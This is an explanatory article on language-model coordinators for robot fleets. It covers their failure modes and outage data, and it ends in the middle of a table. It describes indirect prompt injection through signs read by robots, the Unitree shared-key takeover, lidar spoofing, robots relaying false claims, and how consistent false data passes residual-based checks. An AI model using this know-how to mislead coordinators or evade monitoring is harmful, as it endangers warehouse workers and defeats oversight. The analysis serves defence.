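# Language-model coordinators in robot fleets: single points of failure and how to limit the damage of a compromise

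## How a language model directs a robot fleet

A robot fleet is a group of mobile robots that share a workplace and a source of work. The largest fleets move goods in warehouses. Software decides which robot fetches which shelf, and it has usually been an optimiser, a program that searches for the assignment with the least travel or the earliest finish. In recent years researchers have tried using a large language model instead. The model receives the robots' reports as text and outputs an assignment for each robot. Here, *coordinator* means the model together with its prompts and memory.

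Conventional allocators run auctions among the robots or solve a mathematical programme, and they come with guarantees. But *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that they struggle when one step depends on the meaning of another. In its example, a robot must fetch a voltage meter before anyone can test a switchboard. A language model can take a request for such a job in ordinary words and put the steps in order.

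If every robot takes its orders from one model, that model can become a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole system. Its blast radius (how many robots, how much space and what kinds of action one failure can affect) may then cover the entire site.

### One order on its way down

The example here is an invented warehouse with 200 mobile robots, split into four zones of 50. Each robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. One coordinator sends every robot a new order each minute, for a total of 12,000 orders an hour. These numbers, and the speeds given below for the other layers, are assumptions, and real sites differ.

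Suppose a customer buys a kettle. The purchase goes to the warehouse management system, the database of stock and customer orders. This system calculates that a certain shelf in zone 2 has to reach a packing station in zone 3 within ten minutes, and issues a transport job. It releases jobs in batches every few minutes, and the layer below chooses the robot for each one.

Once a minute, the coordinator receives the open jobs, the latest reports from the robots and the site's standing instructions, such as which aisles are closed. It then writes an assignment, such as "robot 117 takes the shelf to packing station 9", and ordinary software turns the text into a command. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in general form. The model receives task instructions, observations, descriptions of what the robot can do, past dialogue and incoming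 messages. It outputs one action from a fixed set, sometimes with a message, and a parser passes the action to the robot's control software.

The fleet manager, which is conventional software, then turns the assignment into a route and applies traffic rules so that two robots do not enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends. In the example, it updates routes about once a second. Fleet managers and robots from different makers need a common format, and VDA (2026), the German automotive industry association, publishes one called VDA 5050, now at version 3.0. The software vendor FlowFuse (2026) describes an order in this format as a route of points and connecting lines with actions attached, such as pick, drop, wait or charge. The fleet manager can dictate more or less of the route, because VDA lets the operator choose a structure that suits the robots' level of autonomy.

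The onboard controller on robot 117 receives the route, then drives the motors and steers around obstacles, adjusting tens of times a second. A separate safety-rated layer, made of certified hardware and software, can stop the robot whatever the other software commands. It takes its input from the robot's own sensors, decides only whether to stop, and acts within a fraction of a second. VDA 5050 carries reports about this layer but does not implement it. FlowFuse notes that emergency stops and the detection of people stay on the vehicle, under standards such as ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

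The coordinator is far too slow to steer a robot round a person, and no sensible design relies on it for that. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot can cover 90 metres between two orders from the coordinator, 1.5 metres between two updates from the fleet manager, and under 10 centimetres between two cycles of an onboard controller that runs twenty times a second. The coordinator's mistakes unfold more slowly. It can send fifty robots to the same aisle, leave a zone without a charged machine, or park a row of shelves across a fire exit, while each robot involved may work as designed and touch nothing.

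### What comes back up

Robots and sensors send state reports back to the coordinator, describing their position, load, surroundings or progress. According to FlowFuse, a VDA 5050 state message contains position, battery charge, order progress and active errors. A robot with a camera might also describe what is in front of it, including the words on a sign. The coordinator has no other information about the floor, so even a sound model will produce bad orders if the reports are wrong.

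A designer can give the model robots' reports one at a time or combine several robots' reports in a single input, called a shared context. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studies LLaMAR, a simulated household system that uses a shared context. Its Actor module makes a single model call containing every robot's observations and state, and returns one action per robot. This is the natural design because dividing work sensibly among robots requires comparing them. However, it also puts text from one robot's surroundings into the same input the model uses to produce orders for all the others.

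A fault is accidental, such as a dirty sensor reporting a blocked aisle as clear, a server crashing, or the wireless network dropping out. A compromise is an attacker's control or manipulation of part of the system. Some defences work against both because the coordinator may receive the same false report either way. But an attacker chooses the timing and content of the report, and can repeat whatever worked. Operators can use a maintenance log to estimate reasonably well how often sensors get dirty, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how often someone will deliberately falsify sensor reports.

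### Four ways to arrange the models

Using one model to direct all the robots is only one possible design. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared four designs, and later researchers still use its names for them. Huang and colleagues based their 2026 study of attacks on the same classification. In all four designs, the model or models decide each robot's next action, a rule-based checker rejects badly formatted or unavailable actions, the robots act, and the new state goes into the prompt for the next step.

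- CMAS, the centralized system, has a single model that assigns every robot's action. It needs one call per step unless the checker sends the plan back.
- DMAS, the decentralized system, gives each robot its own model. The models take turns in a dialogue, each prompt includes the comments made so far, and the talk ends when one model issues a final plan for everybody.
- HMAS-1 is a hybrid in which a central model proposes a first plan, and the robots' models then hold a dialogue of the DMAS kind starting from it.
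- HMAS-2 keeps the central model in charge. It proposes a plan, each robot's model checks its own part, and the central model revises until no robot's model objects.

Chen and colleagues tested these in four simulated tasks. In BoxNet1, fixed arms pass coloured boxes from square to square towards their goals. BoxNet2 adds crowded corners where boxes can collide. In Warehouse, mobile robots carry boxes along paths and fail if two occupy the same spot. In BoxLift, robots lift boxes together, and the models have to guess each box's weight from its size. Each figure below covers 40 runs with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

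| Task | Robots | DMAS | HMAS-1 | CMAS | HMAS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 4 to 32 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| BoxNet2 | 4 to 32 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 4 to 10 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 62.5% |
| BoxLift | 4 to 10 | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The central plan with robot feedback performed best on every task. In Warehouse, it completed 25 of 40 runs, compared with 6 for the central model alone. The central model alone kept up in the easier tasks when there were few robots, but fell behind as the number grew. Pure dialogue performed worst, largely because the models repeated one another and took many rounds to reach a decision.

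HMAS-2's success took more computation. It made roughly two to fifteen times as many model calls as CMAS, depending on the task, and used about two to twenty-one times as many tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure use. These ratios count only successful plans, so they leave out the computation CMAS used on its many failed runs. HMAS-2 did best when its prompt included a record of past states and actions, and somewhat worse when the prompt also included all the past dialogue.

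These results are historical, and the 15% figure should not be taken as a current model's score. Performance depended heavily on the model. When Chen and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5, success in BoxLift fell from 90% to 12.5% for CMAS and from 100% to 20% for HMAS-2. They also had to limit each prompt to 3,500 tokens, which in a fleet of 200 would leave about 17 tokens per robot, even with no space set aside for instructions. Newer models accept far longer inputs.

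It is harder to judge whether the ranking holds with newer models. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, reports the same pattern across the field: purely central coordination degrades sharply as robots are added, and pure dialogue often underperforms. This gives the ranking some support, though the survey draws partly on Chen and colleagues' own numbers. The original experiments also did not always show a gap. In a three-dimensional simulation with three or six arms, CMAS and HMAS-2 both succeeded in all ten runs of each setting.

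The example warehouse shows why a designer might still choose a single central model. CMAS needs one call a minute. HMAS-2 needs at least 201 if every robot is to act, although the 200 local checks can run in parallel. In DMAS the robots' models take turns, so each has only 0.3 seconds if all of them are to contribute once within the minute. The example therefore uses one central coordinator, which needs the fewest calls but makes the fleet most dependent on a single component.

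### How far this has reached real fleets

Public evidence suggests that the use of language models to direct robot fleets has not progressed very far, although product announcements can give the opposite impression. "AI" in a warehouse covers several things. Daws (2026) reports in *Gartner outlines four AI tiers in warehouse automation* that logistics operators are moving from software trials to live sites, but this describes warehouse AI in general, most of which need not involve a language model giving orders to robots.

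Amazon's DeepFleet is not a language model, though it uses some of the same machinery and is the fleet system most likely to be mistaken for one. Amazon announced it in 2025 as a "generative AI foundation model" that would coordinate robots across its network of more than 300 sites and cut their travel time by 10%. The company did not explain how it arrived at that figure. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes training on robot movement data, which include each robot's position, heading and destination and whether it is carrying a load. The system predicts robots' positions or their moves, such as going forward, turning, loading or waiting.

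The published tests measured prediction, not live control. The researchers ran four versions of the model 60 seconds forward and compared the forecasts with a week of real traffic on seven warehouse floors. The strongest version overall had an average position error of 8.7 metres and came within 3.4% of the true share of time lost to congestion. The researchers hope to build routing and rescheduling on top of the model. No one could give such a model instructions by taping a sign to a shelf, but once it controls traffic, a fault in it could still slow a whole building.

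Conventional optimisers remain the standard of comparison for fleet traffic. *DeepFleet*'s survey of the field names conflict-based search, which plans each robot's path and then resolves the clashes, and prioritized planning, in which robots plan one at a time, each avoiding the paths already planned. Newer commercial products also use search and simulation. Blake (2026), in *Destro AI Lands $8M for Warehouse Robot Coordination*, reports that Yusen Logistics coordinates mobile robots with Destro's software, which allocates tasks by running thousands of simulated scenarios. This method needs no language model, so the deployment is not evidence for a language-model coordinator.

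Other products put a related model inside the robot. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports Nomagic's claim that a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, now runs in live warehouses and has halved the human interventions its robots cause. The claim is about how well the robots do their own work and doesn't address who dispatches a fleet.

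Some existing products fill the coordinator's role, or come close to it. The press release *InOrbit.AI Demonstrates the Future of Multi-Vendor Robot Orchestration and Physical AI* (2026) describes software that sits above several makers' fleet managers and turns warehouse orders into robot missions. InOrbit showed it with robots from several companies at a trade fair in June 2026, and adds an AI "copilot" for operations staff. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* describes a reference design in which language-model agents sit above the warehouse management system, answer questions and recommend actions. NVIDIA calls this system an assistant, meaning that a person stands between the model and the machines.

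Amazon comes closest to a dated plan for deploying a language-model coordinator. In June 2026 it presented a new version of Proteus, its cart-moving robot, that takes conversational instructions from employees. "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing," said Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, and setting priorities is a coordinator's job. But the new version is still in Amazon's laboratories. Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027 and has not said whether one model would direct many robots or each robot would have its own.

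The clearest example of a language model dispatching several physical robots is a prototype by Lee and colleagues. They built a mock power plant on one floor of a building, because safety rules forbid such experiments in a working plant, and put three robots in it: a two-armed robot for electrical panels, a wheeled patrol vehicle and an arm that fetches tools from drawers. A language model running on site splits a command into sub-tasks and, for each one, selects a robot with the right abilities, a skill from that robot's list and a target object. If a step fails, the model plans again. Emergency stops and limits on joint force work independently of the model.

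The best model produced a correct plan for 91.7% of commands overall and 73.3% of the long, many-step ones. That is respectable for a prototype, but the model still planned more than a quarter of the long commands wrongly, with only three robots to track and little or no traffic.

None of these accounts describes a language model dispatching a live warehouse fleet minute by minute. Such a fleet may well exist unreported, since companies have little reason to publish how their dispatch software works. So far, the measurements of how these coordinators fail come from simulations and small laboratory set-ups, and the warehouse with 200 robots is an extrapolation from them.

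## Why one coordinator can fail for the whole fleet

A coordinator can stop sending orders because the model's provider or the network is down. It can also send orders that look valid but are wrong, or an attacker can manipulate it to serve their own goals. In the example warehouse, all 200 robots take their next job from the same model output, so any of these failures can affect all of them.

The failures differ in how much warning they give. If the coordinator stops sending orders, the problem is obvious within minutes, because the robots finish their current jobs and 200 machines stand still. Mistaken orders are harder to notice. If the site's instructions wrongly list a closed aisle as open, the coordinator may send any robot there, and each order will look as well formed as the ones before it. An attacker who controls the coordinator can keep its orders looking ordinary and wait until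 the busiest hour of the year to send harmful ones.

### The arithmetic of silence

Availability is the share of time a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of them. In the example, a job passes through the warehouse management system, the coordinator and the fleet manager, and it stops if any of them is down. If the three fail independently, their availabilities multiply. Three parts at 99.9% give 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7%, which means about 26 hours of downtime a year. The total is smaller if one cloud outage takes all three down at once, because their downtime overlaps. A real chain is longer, since the coordinator usually also needs an internet connection and a login service.

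If the coordinator never fails but each of the 200 robots is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, each robot loses 8.76 hours a year and the fleet loses about 1,750 robot-hours. A coordinator with 99.9% availability causes the same total loss, because it stops all 200 robots for 8.76 hours a year.

A coordinator outage disrupts the warehouse more than independent robot breakdowns do, because it stops every robot at once and leaves none to cover the work. When robots break down independently, all of them are available 82% of the time. Three or more are out together for about ten hours a year, and five or more for about a minute. During these breakdowns, the remaining robots cover the work.

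A backlog makes this worse. If the warehouse normally uses 80% of its capacity, losing five robots still leaves 97.5% available, so no job has to be late. If the whole fleet stops for two hours, two hours of jobs build up, and clearing them with the spare 20% of capacity takes another eight hours.

FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount* puts the cost of warehouse downtime at $5,000 to $100,000 an hour. At those rates, 8.8 hours of downtime a year would cost between $44,000 and $880,000. The range comes from Synergy Logistics, which sells warehouse software designed to keep working through cloud outages, so the upper end deserves some suspicion.

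### Outages on record

OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave first-hand accounts for 2025, with AWS's in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The durations for 2026 come from Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026), ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* and the tracking site IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). An API here is the interface through which a customer's software calls a model.

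| Date | What failed | Duration | Reported cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | OpenAI's API, in part | about 13 hours | routine operating-system update | OpenAI |
| 19–20 October 2025 | many AWS services in northern Virginia | about 14.5 hours | timing fault in address-record software | AWS |
| 20 October 2026 | Google Cloud, one of three London zones | six to eight hours | power failure | Haranas; ITPro |
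| 12–13 November 2026 | Microsoft 365 | over 24 hours | capacity upgrade and a hidden bug | Haranas |
| 13 November 2026 | login to Anthropic's Claude, then its API and other services | 2 hours, then 2.5 hours | not given | Hindustan Times |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic's API, in part | 1 hour 18 minutes | not given | IsAIDownNow |

Several of these outages lasted longer than the 8.8 hours of downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year, but their durations overstate how much service a coordinator would have lost. At the worst point of the June 2025 outage, about a quarter of requests to OpenAI's API failed. Even if that rate had lasted all 13 hours, the failures would have equaled a little over three hours of total outage. A coordinator that needs one good answer a minute could also have retried. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of failing, at least one of four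 attempts would have succeeded 99.6% of the time. Real failures cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026. A list of major outages doesn't show a provider's availability, and many outages affect only one region or product. To know how available its own coordinator is, an operator has to log its own failed calls.

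The AWS outage happened even though AWS had prepared for failures. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program plans the internet address records that lead to it, and three copies of a second program, each in a separate zone, apply the plans. One copy ran late and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the one in use. This left the record empty and the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so staff had to correct it by hand.

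The database was back in under three hours, and recovery took most of the remaining time. AWS manages its physical servers through time-limited leases, many of which had expired while the database was down. So many servers needed new leases at once that leases expired again before the software could finish issuing them. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted the machines involved. Two hundred robots requesting orders at once are a trivial load by comparison, but a recovering model provider also has to handle every other customer's backlog.

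Keeping a second model ready is a common precaution, but one from the same company would have been little help during Anthropic's outage of 23 November. According to IsAIDownNow, Anthropic's notice listed five current Claude models "and other Claude models". A second model from another company is better, though rivals can share suppliers. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble with their connections to Microsoft 365 during Microsoft's November outage. This affected tools attached to the models, not the models themselves, but a fleet that kept its shift plans in Microsoft's software could have lost them with either provider.

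### Counting bad orders

Downtime is the wrong measure for a coordinator that keeps talking. What matters then is how many bad orders go out before somebody stops them:

bad orders = orders per minute × share that are bad × minutes until someone stops them

The example coordinator sends 200 orders a minute. If all of them are bad and the operator takes five minutes to notice and halt the fleet, it will have sent 1,000 bad orders, five to each robot.

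If only one order in a hundred is bad, the fleet looks healthy and nobody may notice for an eight-hour shift. At 200 orders a minute, that shift would include 960 bad orders (200 × 0.01 × 480), nearly as many as in the total failure. An attacker who understands this will keep the share of bad orders low to avoid detection.

The assumed five minutes may be too short. During the October 2025 outage, some of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to produce connection errors at 5:30 in the morning. AWS says its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At the example's rate, 82 minutes is 16,400 orders. Workers on the warehouse floor can see robots piling up in an aisle and stop the fleet before they understand the cause. They are much less likely to notice that the coordinator has been sending stock to the wrong stations for hours.

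The count also weights all bad orders equally. A hundred pointless trips waste some battery, but one order that leaves a shelf across a fire exit could get someone killed in a fire.

### What robots share besides the model

Replacing the model, or giving each robot its own, leaves other shared parts in place.

- The prompt template is the standing text that goes to the model with every request. If someone types the wrong load limit into it, the error can affect orders for every robot until someone corrects it.
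- The map and the list of closed aisles work the same way, and missing data can be as harmful as wrong data. In February 2026 a clean-up job at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. According to Haranas, it withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses and caused a six-hour outage. An empty list of closed aisles might mean that every aisle is open, or that the list failed to load.
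- The login service can fail while the model works. Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today* describes an outage in which most existing chats recovered first, and Anthropic advised people who were logged in not to sign out. A coordinator whose credentials happened to expire at that moment could have lost a working model.
- The update channel delivers the same software to every machine. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) recalls the faulty update of July 2024 from CrowdStrike, a security company. The new content needed 21 inputs, the installed software supplied 20, and Windows computers crashed. An operator who updates 200 robots on the same night is exposed to the same kind of mistake.

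Robots may also share keys, the secret values that protect their messages and prove who is allowed to give them commands.

### The Unitree flaw

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots, and owners connect a new one to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that anyone within range could use this link to take complete control of the robot.

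IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes how the attack works. Set-up messages to the robot must be encrypted, but the encryption key is built into the robot's software, and Makris had published it in July. Anyone with the key can pass the identity check by encrypting one fixed word. The attacker can then put commands where the Wi-Fi name and password should go, and the robot runs them with full privileges.

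The key was the same in every affected robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found it in the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and say the flaw also applies to the four-legged Go2 and B2. A table in their paper lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their text. An entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-60250 Detail* (2025), supports the text by listing one key for the Go2, G1, H1 and B2.

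An attacker would need 200 keys to control 200 robots if each had its own, but has to find a shared key only once. The researchers also warned that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them on its own. Their published proof-of-concept attack only rebooted a robot and did not demonstrate this spread. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) reports that demonstrations at a Shanghai security conference indicated that attacks could spread to nearby robots, including ones not in use.

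A Bluetooth attack requires the attacker, or an infected robot, to be close, but flaws in Unitree's cloud services let attackers work remotely. In a talk listed by CCC, the German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao describe using a flaw in cloud management to take over any G1 connected to the internet. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports a related weakness, in which Unitree's cloud would decrypt the key material of any G1 for any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree says that hackers targeted an older model by obtaining the management key of an outside cloud service and using it to change programs on users' machines.

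Updates may give attackers another way in. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) disclosed that a hard-coded key also protects Unitree's update files. According to the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, the problem appears to affect all of the company's products as of February 2026, but there was no publicly documented way to install a malicious update without the owner noticing.

None of these attacks needed a central coordinator. A fleet of Unitree robots with 200 separate planners would still have had one key.

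### Is a conventional fleet manager any different?

Warehouses depended on central software long before anyone connected a language model to it. *Amazon outage isn't just online* (Lawler, 2021) reported that warehouse robots and delivery vans stood idle when AWS crashed in December 2021. After the October 2025 outage, GeekWire quoted a post on an online forum for Amazon warehouse workers that described a ten-hour wait for the system to return. That is one anonymous post, though GeekWire notes that Amazon's fulfilment software does run on AWS. Other industries have the same problem. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that a routine router replacement at the US aviation regulator in November 2026 led to the country's longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

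The objection is therefore right about a coordinator that stops responding. The fleet already had several single points of failure in series, and the language model adds one more. At 99.9% availability, it adds up to 8.8 hours of downtime a year. The warehouse can avoid even this if the fleet manager can assign jobs by a simple rule while the coordinator is down, such as sending the nearest free robot. The coordinator is then no longer in series, so an outage makes the warehouse less efficient but doesn't stop the robots.

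The objection is much weaker against errors and attacks.

A conventional fleet manager reads a state report as values in fixed fields. A false value, such as one marking a blocked aisle as clear, can make it plan badly, but no value in that field can serve as a command to send the whole fleet to the loading dock. A language model receives reports and instructions together as text, with no firm boundary between them, so a sentence on a sign can act as an order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The talk listed by CCC also describes prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's own robots.

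Ordinary software can also confuse data with commands, as Unitree's robots did when they executed a Wi-Fi password. A programmer can fix this flaw by making the software treat the password only as text. Nobody has an equally dependable fix for a language model, which is built to act on the meaning of what it reads.

A language-model coordinator can also produce different orders from the same reports, because models usually generate text partly at random and a provider may change the model between runs. Some conventional optimisers also use randomness, but a well-built one stays within limits that a programmer wrote down. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence of passing it again for a language model than for such an optimiser.

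It is also hard to list what might go wrong. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, argues that nobody can enumerate what a system that generalises will do, and that one can only watch it. The argument is reasonable, but its main example is poor. Activant says that Waymo suspended its driverless taxis in six cities after empty cars converged on an Atlanta neighbourhood, but the headline of the news article it cites attributes the suspension to cars driving into flooded roads.

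Conventional software also surprises its developers. Nobody at AWS had listed the timing fault in advance, but afterwards AWS could say exactly which check had gone stale and how it would prevent a repeat. When a language model plans a command wrongly, as Lee and colleagues' best model sometimes did, there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. The engineer can change the prompt or the model and rerun the tests, but cannot be sure that the change has not caused a new error elsewhere.

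One advantage of central control is better plans. In all of Chen and colleagues' tasks, central planning with feedback from the robots beat pure dialogue. Dialogue also would not solve the problem of a coordinator that stops responding, because 200 models from one provider would fail together.

A central coordinator also gives investigators one place to look. In the example, they can trace any bad order to the single input that produced it, which contains every report the model had at the time. In a dialogue among 200 models, they would have to work out which message influenced which model. Software other than the coordinator has to keep the log of inputs and orders, or an attacker who compromises the coordinator may be able to edit it.

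Repairs can also reach the whole fleet at once. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* reports that Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, which stopped people from using their accounts to attack other owners' G1s. Problems in the robots' own software remained, and in late August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them.

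## False reports from compromised sensors and robots

The coordinator plans from state reports, so an attacker can misdirect a fleet without compromising the coordinator. They can distort a working sensor's readings from outside, for instance by firing a laser at it, or take over a robot's software and send whatever reports they like.

### From one false report to the fleet's plan

Suppose a pallet has fallen across an aisle in zone 2 of the example warehouse, but robot 117 reports the aisle clear. The coordinator assigns jobs that need the aisle, and the fleet manager routes ten robots a minute through it. Their onboard controllers stop them short of the pallet, so nothing collides, but 30 of the zone's 50 robots are queued after three minutes. The robots at the front report a blocked aisle, which contradicts robot 117, and the coordinator has to decide which report to accept.

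A false position can disrupt both job assignment and traffic control. If robot 117 is standing in a busy junction but reports a position 20 metres away, the coordinator may give it a job because it appears nearest to the shelf. The fleet manager keeps other robots off the empty floor at the reported position and sends them through the junction. They stop when their own sensors detect robot 117, but the fleet manager has no record of anything there and may keep sending more.

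A false report of finished work can go unnoticed on the warehouse floor. Suppose robot 117 reports that it delivered the kettle's shelf to packing station 9, but it left the shelf somewhere else. The coordinator treats the robot as free and the stock database lists the shelf at station 9, so every later job for that shelf starts from the wrong place. Nobody finds out until a packer looks for the shelf.

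*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Bin Khalid and Min, 2026) measures the effect of the opposite false report, in which free floor is reported as blocked. It simulates a warehouse with 3 to 12 robots, where the language-model operator has accepted a false claim about obstacles. The planning software reserves paths one robot at a time, and each new path has to avoid the earlier ones. Rerouting one robot can therefore force a detour on another whose route was nowhere near the supposed obstacle. When the false obstacles enclosed a drop-off point, planning software that used the claim could find no route to it.

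The researchers propose sending a few robots to check a doubtful claim. Any robot that would reach the spot before the inspectors takes a detour, and the rest keep their existing plans. With 12 robots, this avoided 83% to 96% of the extra travel that believing the false claim would have caused, excluding the cases with enclosed drop-off points. With three robots and obstacles across every path, it caused 65% more extra travel than believing the false claim. Checking itself requires travel, and a small fleet has few robots to spare for it. Three simpler checking policies did worse than believing the false claim in every condition for which the researchers report extra travel.

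The claim arrived as a message rather than through a sensor, and the experiment assumed that the operator had already accepted it. The experiment therefore measured the damage from a successful deception, but not how often a deception would succeed.

### Deceiving a working sensor

Many mobile robots find their position with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Software lines up each scan with earlier ones or with a map to calculate how far the robot has moved. An attacker can fire extra pulses at the sensor to add nonexistent walls to the scan.

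Earlier fake-wall attacks worked mainly in bare surroundings, because elsewhere the real features outweighed the fake wall. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work in cluttered places by moving the fake wall back and forth, which keeps the software matching the wrong points. The moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres, enough to put a warehouse robot in the wrong aisle, in 87.2% of simulated attacks on recorded drives, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

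They also tested the attack indoors with a real laser and lidar, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three positioning programs. That figure comes from running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random seeds, not from 100 separate attacks. The sensors were mounted on a test rig, not a working robot. An earlier attack by the same group, *SLAMSpoof* (2025), targeted a ground vehicle outdoors and caused errors of several metres, although the equipment could forge only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

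The attacker must know the robot's route and the lidar's scan pattern, and place a laser beside the route. Warehouse robots repeat their routes, so an insider could learn them easily, but setting up the laser unnoticed would be harder. Newer lidars that randomise the timing of their pulses resist the attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, reports that several of the ways a spoofed lidar can lead to a collision depend on the vehicle prioritising its lidar over its other sensors.

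Wheel counters and inertial sensors offer a defence because they measure the robot's own motion, which a laser cannot change. A method by Nagata and colleagues compares the speed and direction from lidar with those from the motion sensors, and ignores the lidar when the two disagree. In simulation, it detected 97% of the spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct. However, position estimates from motion sensors alone become less accurate as the robot travels, so the robot cannot rely on them for long. The researchers also found it hard to choose the detector's settings for an unknown route.

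Experiments that attack robots through their cameras have mostly measured the robots' movements rather than their reports. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) attacked robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. A small image patch on the robot's arm made it fail every task, and a patch on an object caused a 94.6% failure rate in the longest tasks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that such errors can grow because a wrong movement changes the camera's view, which leads to the next wrong movement. A robot in that state might also describe its surroundings wrongly to a coordinator, but these experiments didn't test that. Instructions planted as text in a camera's view are a separate danger.

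An attacker can falsify positions without interfering with any robot. Some indoor fleets navigate by markers on the floor or by radio beacons. If someone moves a marker two metres, every robot that relies on it will misjudge its own position by two metres, even though its camera works perfectly.

Replayed data is harder to spot because it was once true. An attacker on the network records a genuine report that an aisle is clear and sends it again after a pallet has fallen there. The report has the right format, believable values and a valid digital signature. The signature shows who wrote the message but not that it is recent. The usual remedy is to include a counter and a time in the signed message, and to reject any report that is too old or whose counter has not advanced. This stops an outsider, but a compromised robot holds its own signing key and can put the current time on an old reading.

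### A robot that lies about itself

Comparing lidar with wheel counters helps only while the robot's software has not been compromised. An attacker with full control of a robot, as the Unitree flaw allowed, can fake both readings so that they agree. Even without taking over the software, an outsider can get a robot's language model to pass on false claims, such as the progress and inspection reports that Huang and colleagues used.

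False reports can differ only slightly from accurate ones. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) built a tool that searches for false data that can mislead robots' collision-avoidance software, for example to herd the robots somewhere. The stealthy versions stay within the normal range of sensor noise, so checking the size of the error in a single report would not catch them. Georgia Tech describes another attack, in which a mobile robot follows a mirrored or rescaled version of its path without its controller detecting the change. The researchers' defence relies on a signature that attackers could eventually learn by observation, so operators would have to change it often.

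A better safeguard is to check the robot's reports against evidence it doesn't control. When robot 117 reports a delivery to station 9, software can wait for the station's scanner to read the shelf's tag before marking the job done. A ceiling camera can also check the robot's position. The attacker then has to compromise the scanner or the camera as well as the robot.

### Why consistent lies pass

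Power grids had this problem before robot fleets did. A grid's control room estimates the state of the network from many meters, and uses the surplus of measurements to find bad ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can defeat this check completely. They model the measurements as

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m measurements, and e is the measurement error. H is a table of numbers that converts any state of the grid into the readings its meters should give. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

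Now suppose the attacker adds an error a to the measurements, and chooses a = Hc, where c is any shift they want. The measurements become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the readings that honest meters would have given if the true state had been x + c. The best estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before the attack, so if the unaltered readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too, however strict the threshold.

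The same thing happens with two sensors that measure how far robot 117 is along an aisle. Its true position is 10 metres. Both sensors measure the same quantity, so H is a column of two ones and the estimate is the average of their readings. The alarm threshold is 0.5 metres.

| Case | Lidar | Floor-marker camera | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 10.1 m | 9.9 m | 10.0 m | 0.14 m | no |
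| Lidar shifted by 2 m | 12.1 m | 9.9 m | 11.0 m | 1.56 m | yes |
| Both shifted by 2 m | 12.1 m | 11.9 m | 12.0 m | 0.14 m | no |

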